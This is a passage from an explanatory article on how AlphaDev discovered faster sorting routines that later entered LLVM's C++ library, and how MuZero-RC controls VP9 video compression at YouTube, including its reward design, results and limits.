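A correct but slow program counts as a loss, just like an incorrect one. The player can't delete or change an earlier instruction, so it can only make up for a mistake by adding more instructions.

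AlphaDev's network reads the two halves of the state separately. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads the list of instructions, and a smaller network reads the contents of memory and registers. AlphaDev uses AlphaZero's search, and the team trained it from scratch, without example programs. Each task took at most two days, with up to 16 TPU cores for training and up to 512 copies of AlphaDev playing games.

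The team also wrote six pruning rules, which remove moves before the search considers them:

| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Read memory locations in order. | Redundant programs |
| 2. Start using registers in order. | Redundant programs |
| 3. Never compare with a memory location or conditionally move to one. | Illegal moves |
| 4. Read and write each memory location only once. | Unwanted programs |
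| 5. Never use a register that holds nothing yet. | Illegal moves |
| 6. Never make two comparisons in a row. | Redundant programs |

The team uses the word "illegal" in rules 3 and 5, but this is partly a convention of the game. A real processor can compare a register with a memory location, or read a register that the program has not filled.

Rule 2 removes duplicate programs that differ only in how their registers are named. Rule 1 similarly removes duplicates that differ only in how their inputs are numbered, because a program for a fixed number of elements has to sort them whatever order they start in. Rule 6 stops the player from making two comparisons in a row, because the second would overwrite the result of the first.

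Rule 4 is different because it excludes correct programs that don't duplicate others, such as one that reads a number from memory twice to avoid copying it between registers. The team apparently did not enforce every rule in every run. Mankowitz and colleagues list among AlphaDev's discoveries a 17-instruction program for sort 3 that reads the third number twice and the first number last. A 20-instruction program makes two comparisons in a row.

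To prove that no program in this game sorts three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions, the team had to cover about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with pruning. (Shorter programs exist if other instructions are allowed.) The team's method could not produce such a proof for four or more numbers.

### Scoring length or speed

People want a fast program, but length is much easier to score because it only requires counting instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues tested how well length predicts running time. They used a variant of AlphaDev that changes programs at random to generate correct programs of many lengths, then timed them. A correlation of 1 between length and running time means that time rises in a straight line with length, 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that time falls in a straight line as length increases.

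| Task | Correlation of length and running time |
|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 1.00 |
| Sort 4 | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 | 0.98 |
| Sort 6 | 0.99 |
| Sort 7 | 0.98 |
| VarSort3 | 0.65 |
| VarSort4 | −0.02 |
| VarSort5 | −0.68 |

For the fixed sorts, program length is an excellent proxy for speed because the programs have no branches, so the processor executes every instruction every time. Variable sorts have to branch on the length of the list. Instructions in a branch that the processor skips add little time, but a badly placed branch can add a lot. Rewarding the player for short programs in VarSort5 would therefore tend to produce slow ones.

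The team therefore scored the variable sorts on measured running time. For each program, a separate timing service made 1,000 measurements, each on 10,000 random inputs. The team used the fifth percentile, meaning that only 5% of the measurements were faster. An average would be less reliable, because disturbances on a shared machine, such as another process interrupting the program, mostly slow a run down and rarely speed it up. The team took the measurements on 10 machines during training and on 100 for the final comparison with human programs.

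As in AlphaTensor's speed experiment, the network predicts running times during the search. It has a second value output (a "head") for them, next to the one that predicts correctness. The search uses these predictions, and the timing service measures fewer than 0.002% of the programs. For a task in which AlphaDev explores 12 million programs, the most in any experiment, that would be fewer than 240. The two outputs also worked much better than a single one that predicted the whole score.

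A longer program can run faster than a shorter one. For one programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's solution has 29 instructions and the human one has 13, but AlphaDev's is about 12% faster because it replaces slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

### Testing every ordering, including ties

A sorting program of this kind contains no fixed numbers and only compares its inputs with one another, so it treats 10, 500, 20 exactly as it treats 1, 3, 2. This leaves finitely many cases to test, and a program that passes all of them is correct for every input.

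Three different numbers can come in six orders. Ties add six cases in which exactly two of the numbers are equal and one in which all three are, for a total of 13. For N inputs, the total is the sum, over k from 1 to N, of the number of ways to divide the inputs into k groups, with the numbers within each group equal, times the k! ways to rank the groups. For N = 3 this is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 13.

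| Elements | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties | Lists of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

The ties may look unnecessary, since it doesn't matter which of two equal numbers comes first. But consider these three instructions:

1. Compare a with b.
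2. If a was less, copy a to x.
3. If a was greater, copy b to x.

When a and b differ, x ends up with the smaller one. When they are equal, neither copy happens, and x keeps its old value. If that value was 7, a program with this step could "sort" the list 2, 2 into 7, 2, yet it would pass every test without ties.

Ullrich and Hack, who built their own search for sorting programs, test only the orderings without ties and argue that this is sufficient. The example shows that it is not, because their instruction set has exactly these two conditional moves, one for "less" and one for "greater". (The three-number program that they print does handle ties correctly.)

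### Can zeros and ones replace all these tests?

With six or more elements, the number of tests slowed AlphaDev's training considerably. Ordinary sorting networks need fewer tests because of the zero-one principle, by which a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. If this principle applied to AlphaDev's programs, a program that sorts seven elements would need 128 tests instead of 47,293.

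Ullrich and Hack write that the principle does not apply when comparing and moving are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that it can fail in this setting. Their counterexample is a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1.

Ties are again the cause. Proofs of the principle use a threshold to turn a list of numbers into 0s and 1s. With a threshold of 4, every number from 4 up becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so 2 and 3 both become 0. Comparing 2 with 3 gives "less", but comparing 0 with 0 gives "equal", so a conditional move may happen for the original numbers and not for the 0s and 1s. This is harmless in a full compare-and-swap, because swapping two equal values changes nothing. But a conditional move on its own may copy an unrelated number, and then the two runs diverge.

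Mankowitz and colleagues then prove that the principle does hold for a restricted class of programs. Suppose a conditional move in such a program copies p over q, and the latest comparison was between u and v. If the move depends on "less" or "greater or equal", then p and q must both lie between u and v, inclusive, whenever u < v. If it depends on "greater" or "less or equal", the same must hold whenever u > v. When the threshold turns u and v into the same digit, it then turns p and q into that digit too, so it makes no difference whether the move happens.

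Checking this condition directly would save nothing, because it would mean running the program on all the orderings again. A second theorem gives a condition that the game can check using only inputs of 0s and 1s. Whenever u and v are equal on such an input, p and q must both equal them. Every program that meets this second condition also meets the first. The game can treat any conditional move that would violate the second condition as illegal, so the player builds only programs in the restricted class.

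The two papers are consistent. Both state that the principle does not hold in general for programs of this kind. Ullrich and Hack need a test that works for all such programs. Mankowitz and colleagues used the shortcut only for six to eight elements, and in doing so gave up some correct programs.

For these larger sorts, they also replaced AlphaZero's exact rules with MuZero's learned model to speed up the search, and they gave AlphaDev correct but imperfect solutions to learn from. This version found programs shorter than the human benchmarks by three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8.

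### The swap move

AlphaDev's best-known discovery saves one instruction in the three-number network. After the first compare-and-swap, B ≤ C. The other two compare-and-swaps then produce three outputs:

- smallest: min(A, B, C)
- middle: max(min(A, C), B)
- largest: max(A, C)

Since B ≤ C, min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B). The team calls this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move.

It is less obvious why it saves an instruction. The second compare-and-swap finds the smaller of A and C, which I will call T here for short. The third puts T and B in order, and the standard code begins by copying T to a spare register. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, goes through a full program line by line and identifies this copy as the instruction that can go. A register that still holds A can take the place of the copy, for the following reason:

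- If B ≤ T, the smallest number is B. A conditional move writes B into the register, so its old contents don't matter.
- If T < B, then T can't be C, because C is at least B. T must therefore be A, which is already in the register.

For the list 2, 3, 1, the first compare-and-swap gives B = 1 and C = 3, so T is 2. B is smaller than T, so the program writes 1 over the 2 in A's register. For 1, 3, 2, B is 2 and T is 1, so A's register already holds the correct value.

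This version of the program is correct but breaks the zero-one condition. With the inputs 1, 0, 0, the last comparison is between two 0s, while A's register holds a 1. The 17-instruction program in the team's list works slightly differently and meets the condition.

A similar shortcut, the copy move, works on part of a network that sorts eight numbers. Earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so min(A, C, D) equals min(A, C), which saves one instruction.

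### What AlphaDev found

When Mankowitz and colleagues scored programs on length, AlphaDev matched or beat every human benchmark:

| Task | Instructions in the human benchmark | Instructions in AlphaDev's program | Instructions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 29 |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 52 |
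| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 4 |

In separate runs, they scored programs on measured running time. The figures below come from a counter of processor clock cycles:

| Task | AlphaDev's time | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSort3 | 236,498 | 246,040 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 279,339 | 294,963 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 312,079 | 331,198 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 97,184 | 295,358 | 67.1% |
| Contest problem | 75,973 | 86,056 | 11.7% |

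The variable sorts became up to 45% shorter in the first set of runs but only 4 to 6% faster in the second. Part of the difference in length comes from the design of the human benchmark, which checks the list's length and jumps to a complete, separate network for that length. AlphaDev's VarSort4 shares code between lengths. If there are more than two numbers, it sorts the first three, then uses a simplified routine to insert the fourth if there is one.

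VarInt, a routine from Google's data format Protocol Buffers, decodes whole numbers from a series of bytes. Each byte carries seven digits of the binary number and one extra bit that is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 takes two bytes, 10101100 and 00000010. A decoder normally needs one instruction to test the extra bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found a single addition that does both, and its branch-free program is about three times as fast as the human-written one.

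The evidence of correctness is weaker for VarInt than for sorting. The team tested VarInt on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, which does not prove that it is correct for every input.

DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns data into short codes so that programs can look it up quickly. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports a hashing function that is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and is now part of Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library.

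### From assembly to the C++ library

C++ programmers rarely write processor instructions themselves, and each type of processor has its own. DeepMind's team therefore worked out what AlphaDev's programs do and rewrote them in C++. The C++ version uses expressions of the form "this value if the test is true, otherwise that one", which compilers often turn into conditional moves, though the code can't guarantee it.

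The translated code has two building blocks, an ordinary compare-and-swap and a three-number step that contains the swap move. Sort 3 uses one of each. Sort 5 uses three of each, which corresponds to a 43-instruction program. The team chose this program over AlphaDev's 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++. Sort 4 uses the standard network of five compare-and-swaps.

Mankowitz and colleagues timed the new library against the old one on three processors. Negative numbers mean that the new code takes less time:

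| Elements | Whole numbers, Intel Skylake | Whole numbers, ARMv8 | Whole numbers, AMD Zen 2 | Decimals, Intel Skylake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
| 4 | −63.9% | −57.5% | −69.9% | −69.2% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change | +1.2% |

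The whole numbers here are 32-bit, and the decimals are floating-point numbers. DeepMind announced gains of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 elements. The table supports both figures, but 1.7% is the result for one processor, and long lists of decimals became slightly slower on Skylake. Gains or losses of 1 or 2% call for some caution, because the same tests show changes from −7% to +4% on lists of one element, where there is nothing to sort.

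The result for sort 4 suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing branches with conditional moves, which people already knew how to do. The sort 4 code contains no new trick, but its running time still fell by more than half on every processor. The swap move removes only one instruction from sort 3 and three from sort 5.

The code reached LLVM in January 2022, before the paper came out. DeepMind's Marco Gelmi submitted it under the username marcogelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, and the review took more than two months. The patch initially covered only whole numbers, and Gelmi added decimals after a reviewer asked whether it could cover more types. For another suggested type, a whole number that may be missing, the new code sorted four elements about 14% more slowly on an ARM processor, apparently because the compiler did not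 produce conditional moves.

A bigger problem was that the branch-free code makes more comparisons on average than the old code. C++ lets programmers supply their own rule for which element comes first, and if that rule is slow to compute, the extra comparisons would make sorting slower. Louis Dionne, the maintainer with final approval, suggested using the new code only for simple comparisons such as "less than". Gelmi agreed, and Dionne accepted the patch on 6 April 2022. The speed score in AssemblyGame could not have revealed this problem, because comparing two numbers in the game always takes one fast instruction.

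The review also led Gelmi to add a missing check to the library's tests. They had verified that the output was in order but not that it contained the same elements as the input, so a routine that replaced every number with 0 would have passed.

### The code since then

The routines are still in the library, though people have rewritten the code around them. In August 2024, LLVM developer Nikolas Klauser simplified how the sort function chooses between branch-free and ordinary routines. Within weeks, Di Bella (2024) reported in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* that sorting collections of 300 elements or fewer had become about 20% slower. In the same discussion, Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5 to 25%, depending on the platform. Sorting lists of more than 5,000 elements had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko's team mostly sorted short lists.

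According to LLVM's change log, Dionne reversed the change on 20 September 2024 and Klauser restored it on 30 October. In the note *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, Klauser (2024) argues that the change is worth having overall because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger inputs. A later version of LLVM's source code still contains the three routines and the step with the swap move. The sort function uses them for simple comparisons of ordinary numbers.

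Outside LLVM, the benefit depends on the sorting program around the routines. Justine wrote a simple sort function that processed 255 megabytes a second with AlphaDev's routines and 275 without them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, used the routines for six, seven and eight elements in merge sort and made it at least 1.5 times as fast. The same routines made almost no difference on random lists in quick sort, which divides a list into smaller and larger numbers. The merge sort comparison favors AlphaDev's routines, because the baseline kept dividing until it reached single elements, and any good routine for short lists would have saved some of that work.

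## How does MuZero control the compression of YouTube videos?

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev found algorithms that people could inspect, rewrite and use without the player. MuZero-RC doesn't produce a reusable algorithm, because every video needs its own series of compression settings. YouTube therefore has to run the trained player itself, on videos that were not used in training.

### One number per frame

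A codec is a program that compresses video for storage and streaming and decompresses it for viewing. YouTube widely uses the VP9 format, and DeepMind's team worked with libvpx, an open-source VP9 encoder. To save space, the encoder predicts most frames from frames it has already encoded and stores only the difference between the prediction and the real picture.

The encoder then turns this difference into a list of numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns, and rounds them. This rounding is called quantization, and the quantization parameter (QP) sets its step size. If one of the numbers is 37 and the step is 4, the encoder stores 9 and the viewer's device reconstructs 36. With a step of 10, the encoder stores 4 and the device reconstructs 40, which is a larger error. Larger steps also turn many small numbers into 0, and zeros take very few bits to store. A QP of 0 gives the smallest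 step and 255 the largest.

In Google's *VP9 Bitrate Modes in Detail*, the same film clip takes up 711.8 megabytes at the finest of three quality settings and 4.5 megabytes at the coarsest.

A video's bitrate is the number of bits it uses per second. Rate control means choosing the QPs so that the video looks as good as possible without exceeding a target bitrate. In the mode that DeepMind's team used, libvpx goes through the video twice:

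1. In the first pass, it divides every frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and makes a quick prediction of each block, once from the same frame and once from other frames. It records statistics such as the size of the prediction errors and the amount of motion.
2. In the second pass, it uses these statistics to decide which frames will serve as references for others. It then encodes the frames one after another, with one QP for each.

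Some of the reference frames are hidden from the viewer and exist only to improve the prediction of other frames. The mode has a variable bitrate, so one frame can use far more bits than the next, and the target applies to the whole video.

### Why the bits need planning

At a target of 512 kilobits per second (kbps), for example, a 5-second clip may use 2.56 million bits. If the clip has 150 frames, that is about 17,000 bits per frame. An uncompressed frame of 854 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes almost 10 million.

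Mandhane and colleagues describe a video that shows someone talking in its first half and a sports highlight in its second. The talking half is easy to predict because little moves. A controller that based its choices only on the current frame might use too many bits on fine detail there, leaving too few for the sports highlight.

The team measures quality as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels (dB):

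PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. At 38.2 dB, pixel values are typically off by about 3.

Here are two ways to spend the same budget on the talking-and-sports clip, with invented figures for the errors:

| Plan | Error in quiet half | Error in action half | Average error | PSNR |
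|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bits for both halves | 5 | 40 | 22.5 | 34.6 dB |
| More bits for the action | 8 | 28 | 18 | 35.6 dB |

The second plan slightly worsens the quiet half but raises the clip's score by 1 dB, because most of the total error comes from the action.

Giving busy frames more bits is sensible, but the best allocation also depends on which frames serve as references for others. If a reference frame is blurred, every frame predicted from it starts with a worse prediction and needs more bits to correct it. It may therefore be better to give more bits to a still frame that many others depend on than to a busy frame that no others depend on. How many more depends on the QPs of the later frames, which the controller has yet to choose.

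### The rules of the game

Mandhane and colleagues write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. This is the usual decision process with two additions, a cost and a limit that the total cost must not exceed. Its formulation is as follows:

- State: the first-pass statistics for every frame in the video; the QP, bits and PSNR of each frame encoded so far; the position and type of the next frame; the video's length; the target bitrate; and the fraction of the target used so far.
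- Move: a QP from 0 to 255 for the next frame.
- Effect: the encoder compresses the frame with that QP and goes on to the next one.
- Score: the PSNR of the finished video, which counts only at the end.
- Limit: the bitrate of the finished video must not exceed the target.
- End: the game stops after the last frame.

The state includes no pictures. The statistics show that a frame is hard to predict, but not whether the difficult part is a face or a patch of grass. But they cover the whole video from the start, so the player has information about a scene change long before the encoder reaches it.

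With 256 possible moves per frame, a 150-frame clip has about 10³⁶¹ possible games. But each move controls little, because the encoder still makes the predictions, chooses the references and writes the file. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the controller as replacing "a narrow codec decision inside an existing encoder".

### A learned model of the encoder

Mixed integer linear programming, a standard optimization method, requires an explicit linear formula, but the encoder is a black box and does not provide one. MuZero therefore searches using its learned dynamics model instead of the encoder.

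Mandhane and colleagues made the model predict more than the original MuZero did. Besides the policy and the value, its networks predict four quantities:

- the PSNR of the frame just encoded
- the number of bits that frame used (as a logarithm)
- the PSNR of the whole video
- the bitrate of the whole video

The team found these extra predictions crucial. This is probably because a single result at the end of a game gives little information about which of 150 choices mattered, while the bits and PSNR of each frame show the effect of a QP almost immediately.

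The training set consisted of 20,000 videos lasting 3 to 7 seconds, each with five possible target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps. MuZero learned from its own attempts, without examples from another controller. Training took 15 hours and produced 400 million encoded frames. Six TPUs were enough for the neural networks, but the encoder needed 3,000 processor cores.

### Competing with its own past

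At the same target, a lecture might reach 45 dB with careless choices and a football match only 32 dB with excellent ones. The team therefore scores each attempt against the player's own past results for that video and target, a method they call self-competition.

For every pair of video and target, the program keeps moving averages of two numbers. One is the PSNR. The other is the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. When the player finishes a new encoding, the program compares it with these averages in a fixed order:

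1. If the new encoding or the past average is over the target, the overshoots decide. The player gets +1 if the new overshoot is smaller and −1 if it is larger. Any result within the target counts as an overshoot of zero.
2. If both are within the target, the PSNRs decide. The player gets +1 if the new PSNR is higher and −1 if it is lower.

Three examples show how this works:

| Past average | New encoding | Deciding comparison | Return |
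|---|---|---|---|
| Within target, 38.2 dB | Within target, 38.5 dB | Quality: 38.5 is higher than 38.2 | +1 |
| Within target, 38.2 dB | 6 kbps over, 39.4 dB | Overshoot: 6 is more than 0 | −1 |
| 10 kbps over, 38.9 dB | 6 kbps over, 38.6 dB | Overshoot: 6 is less than 10 | +1 |

In the second example, the new encoding has about 24% less squared error than the past average, but it still loses because it overshoots the 512 kbps target by 6 kbps, which is only 1.2%. Mandhane and colleagues say that small overshoots are acceptable in practice, so the game is stricter than it needs to be. In the third example, the player wins with an encoding that is over the target and worse in quality, because it is closer to the target than before. The player therefore tends to learn to meet the target first and improve quality afterwards.

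The program then updates the averages. In the published pseudocode, each new average is 90% the new encoding's value and 10% the old average. After the first example, the average PSNR becomes 0.1 × 38.2 + 0.9 × 38.5 = 38.47 dB, which is the figure to beat next time. The averages for every pair start at 30 dB PSNR and zero overshoot.

The reward doesn't depend on the size of a win, so an encoding that beats the player's average by 0.01 dB earns the same +1 as one that beats it by a full decibel. This puts lectures and football matches on the same scale, but it means that the player learns to beat its average as often as possible, which isn't quite the same as achieving the highest average quality.

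The method needs more averages and more encodings as the training set grows. With 20,000 videos and five targets, the program has to keep 100,000 pairs of averages, and the player has to encode each video at each target several times before the averages are a useful standard. If a typical clip has 150 frames, the 400 million frames amount to about 27 encodings of each video at each target. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a neural network might eventually predict the averages for videos that the player has not yet encoded.

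### Why a fixed price does not work

The standard way to handle a limit like the target bitrate is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit into a price. The player's score becomes

PSNR − λ × (bitrate − target)

where λ is the price, in decibels, of each kilobit per second. Training alternates between improving the player at the current price and adjusting the price, which rises when the player exceeds the target and falls when it has bits to spare.

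The right penalty λ differs from video to video. If λ is 0.005 dB per kbps, 100 extra kbps lower the score by 0.5 dB. In a clip where those 100 kbps would improve the PSNR by 1 dB, the player scores higher by using them, even if this takes the bitrate over the target. In a clip where they would add only 0.2 dB, it scores higher by leaving them unused, even if the bitrate is far below the target. Meeting the target on every video would therefore require a separate λ for each combination of video and target. Changing λ during training also makes learning unstable, because the player has to keep adapting to a new scoring rule.

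Mandhane and colleagues show that self-competition can be written in the same form, with a penalty weight of 1. But quality and overshoot are each scored as a win or a loss against the past average, and only one of them counts in any given game. This means nobody has to decide how many decibels of quality offset a kilobit of overshoot.

The team tested the standard method by using it to train a MuZero player, keeping almost everything else the same. They needed several rounds of tuning to get a stable run at all.

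### Results on 3,062 clips

Mandhane and colleagues compared MuZero-RC with libvpx's own rate control on videos from a public YouTube collection of user-made content, which they resized to 480 lines and cut into 3,062 five-second clips. Each controller encoded every clip at nine target bitrates, from 256 to 768 kbps in steps of 64, making 27,558 encodings. The team trained each version of MuZero-RC five times from different random starting points, or seeds, and averaged the results.

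The main measure is the BD-rate (Bjøntegaard delta rate). For each controller, the nine encodings of a clip give a curve of quality against bitrate. BD-rate is the average difference in bitrate between two such curves at equal quality, over the quality range they share. A BD-rate of −5% means the new controller needs 5% fewer bits on average for the same measured quality.

The team also tested an "augmented" version of MuZero-RC. Its quality comparison during training uses PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot instead of PSNR alone. An encoding 20 kbps below the target has an overshoot of −20 and gets a bonus of 0.1 dB, so the player can win by saving bits when it can't improve the picture. The factor 0.005 is roughly the average PSNR gain, in decibels, from one extra kilobit per second in the training videos.

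| Measure | libvpx | Lagrangian player | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD-rate, PSNR | baseline | +256.37% | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| BD-rate, SSIM | baseline | +41.44% | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| BD-rate, VMAF | baseline | +195.12% | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Encodings over target | 64.00% | 25.83% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Encodings more than 5% over | 6.13% | 25.49% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Encodings within 5% of target | 71.34% | 0.68% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

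The Lagrangian player needed more than three and a half times as many bits as libvpx for the same PSNR. Only 0.68% of its encodings landed within 5% of the target. About a quarter were more than 5% over, and nearly three quarters were more than 5% under, as one would expect if the penalty on bits was too low for some videos and too high for others. This was a single run of a method that is hard to tune, so a better-tuned version might do less badly, but it would have to improve a great deal to be useful.

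MuZero-RC's gain is modest but consistent across seeds, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A saving of 4.72% would reduce a bitrate of 512 kbps to about 488 kbps. The results cover one resolution, one range of targets and one encoder speed setting, so they don't show how large the gain would be for high-definition video.

MuZero-RC exceeded the target in 20% of cases and libvpx in 64%, but most of libvpx's overshoots were small. MuZero-RC overshot by more than 5% in 2% of cases, and libvpx did so in 6%.

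The augmented version saves more bits at equal quality but lands within 5% of the target 70% of the time instead of 84%. Whether this makes it better depends on the purpose. The original task was to get the best picture out of a given bit budget, so unused bits are wasted, but a company that pays to store and send the video saves money by using fewer bits. Adding one small term to the score moved the player from the first aim toward the second.

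### Measured quality and what viewers see

MuZero-RC trained on PSNR, and its gains on the same encodings are smaller under SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, and VMAF, a Netflix measure designed to predict how viewers would rate a video. The saving at equal VMAF is 0.53%, about a ninth of the saving at equal PSNR. For the augmented version, the VMAF saving is a little under a third of the PSNR saving.

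PSNR is a proxy for how good a video looks. An error of three steps lowers it equally in a face and in gravel, although a viewer is much more likely to notice the error in the face. Some ways of reducing squared error also make a video look better, and others hardly do. Training on PSNR doesn't favor the first kind, so part of the player's gain comes from changes that raise PSNR but that viewers would hardly notice. VMAF is also a proxy, so the true benefit to viewers could be larger or smaller than 0.53%. But a smaller gain on VMAF than on PSNR is what one would expect from a player trained on PSNR.

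DeepMind's Chenjie Gu, who worked on MuZero-RC, said in an interview for *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) that the controller had trouble with slideshows in practice. Viewers look at the slides, but it often gave more bits to the short transitions between them and too few to the slides.

The arithmetic of PSNR can produce exactly this behavior. Imagine a clip with 120 frames of still slides and 30 frames of transitions. These figures are again invented:

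| Plan | Error in slides | Error in transitions | Average error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the slides | 2 | 60 | 13.6 | 36.8 dB |
| Favor the transitions | 4 | 40 | 11.2 | 37.6 dB |

The second plan doubles the error in the part that people look at and still scores better, because the transitions account for most of the total. The same calculation applied to the talking-and-sports clip, where moving bits to the difficult frames was the right decision. The state doesn't include what viewers care about, so the player can tell the two cases apart only by patterns in the statistics, and its score doesn't reward it for doing so.

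YouTube's engineers used hard-coded rules for slideshows to fix the problem. They could also have changed the score. Mandhane and colleagues mention that VMAF could replace PSNR, and that the goal of the game could instead be to minimize the bitrate for a required level of quality. But a new measure would miss some flaws too, and a rule for one known type of video is quicker to check.

### Search in training, none in the evaluation

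MuZero-RC ran its 200 search simulations per frame only during training. In the evaluation, the controller ran its networks once per frame on the current state and chose the QP to which the policy network gave the highest probability. Mandhane and colleagues say they left out the search because rate control should not take much time. All the MuZero-RC results in the table come from this controller without search.

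The team did not publish results with the search switched on, so outsiders can't tell how much skipping it reduces quality. The policy network had already learned to imitate the search's choices during training, and was evidently good enough on its own to beat libvpx.

The encodings still look planned. In one clip, the scene changes near the end. libvpx had run out of bits by then and encoded the last few frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved some from the first 140 frames. In another, MuZero-RC lowered the quality of the first 60 frames to improve the more complex frames that followed. In a third, it used extra bits on a reference frame, which improved every frame after it. With a lyric video, libvpx overshot the target by about 5%, but MuZero-RC hit it by using fewer bits early.

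Mandhane and colleagues present these cases as evidence of better planning. The foresight is real in the sense that early choices suit later frames, but the controller did not simulate any futures while it encoded these clips. It had the first-pass statistics for the whole clip, and a network that had learned from millions of searched games which QPs tend to work out well. (This matters for whether the controller that people use is an agent or a tool.)

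MuZero-RC sometimes allocates bits differently from human experts. According to Gu, the rule of thumb is to give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero-RC often gave many bits to only one of the two, because the other then needed far fewer.

### On YouTube

DeepMind announced in February 2022 that the system had reduced bitrate by an average of 4% on a large and varied set of videos since its launch on part of YouTube's live traffic. DeepMind said the saving came without loss of quality but did not name a quality measure. The 4% is therefore hard to compare with the 4.72% and 6.28% from the evaluation, which also used only short, low-resolution clips.

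Accounts of how widely YouTube used MuZero differ slightly. DeepMind wrote that it was used on "a portion" of live traffic, while Anton Zhernov, one of the lead developers, told Kahn on the same day that it was used on most, but not all, videos. Both can be true, since YouTube also encodes videos in formats other than VP9.

Zhernov also said that the team wanted MuZero to control more settings than the QP. By June 2023, MuZero was also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). The company reported further savings from this but gave no figure. This changed the formulation of the game, because in the 2022 version the encoder made these decisions and MuZero had to work around them.

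libvpx has a standard socket for controllers of this kind. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, a source file from version 1.16.0 of the library, defines what an outside controller receives and what it may send back. The encoder supplies the first-pass statistics and the target bitrate, and after each frame it reports the bits used. The controller can return a QP from 0 to 255, a grouping of frames, and a third number that sets how the encoder weighs bits against errors in its own smaller decisions. If the controller returns −1 instead of a QP, the encoder uses its default choice.

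The file does not name MuZero, and it doesn't exactly match the published game. For each frame, the encoder reports the bits and the QP actually used, but not the PSNR, which was part of MuZero-RC's state. Mandhane and colleagues used a different interface to libvpx for their experiments. YouTube's version may use either interface or something internal.

### Newer codecs

VP9 is no longer YouTube's newest format. *YouTube добавит поддержку AV2 в начале 2027 года, Intel готовит SVT-AV2* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, cites an industry statement that 90% of YouTube's content was available in the newer AV1 format by March 2026. The next format, AV2, should be 25 to 32% more efficient than AV1, according to *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less* (McNeal, 2026). YouTube plans to introduce it in early 2027, at first only on the web. A new format can therefore save several times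 as much data as MuZero-RC did, but it requires new software on viewers' devices, whereas any existing VP9 decoder can play video encoded with a better rate controller.

Mandhane and colleagues expected their method to carry over to other codecs, because self-competition does not depend on VP9. In May 2026, libaom, an open-source encoder for AV1, gained an interface for external rate control, which may be a step towards supporting controllers of this type. AOMedia's *libaom v3.14.0 Pinkie Pie Released* (2026) describes the interface as experimental. Its source file (AOMedia, 2025) closely follows the one in libvpx, including the range of QPs and the use of −1 for the default.

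An interface can exist without anything connected to it, and Google does not appear to have published an account of MuZero controlling AV1 or AV2. Google DeepMind's undated project page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, describes MuZero in the present tense as helping to compress YouTube videos, but does not name a format.

Researchers have also applied learned rate control to neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress video. *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026) trains one network to make the choices and a second to estimate how good they are. Like the MuZero-RC evaluation, it measures the result by BD-rate and by how far the bitrate is from the target.

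## What did people decide in these games, and what did learned search add?

People had settled much of what AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and MuZero-RC could find before any of them made a move. This table shows who settled what:

| System | State | Moves | Score | Limits | Training data | Verifier | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The team | The team, including the allowed entries | The team; chips supplied running times | The team | The team's synthetic games, then the player's own | Exact subtraction, built into the game | Researchers study and combine the schemes |
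| AlphaDev | The team | Processor designers; the team removed some | The team; test machines supplied running times | The team | Mostly the player's own games | The team's test inputs | Engineers rewrite the programs and reviewers decide |
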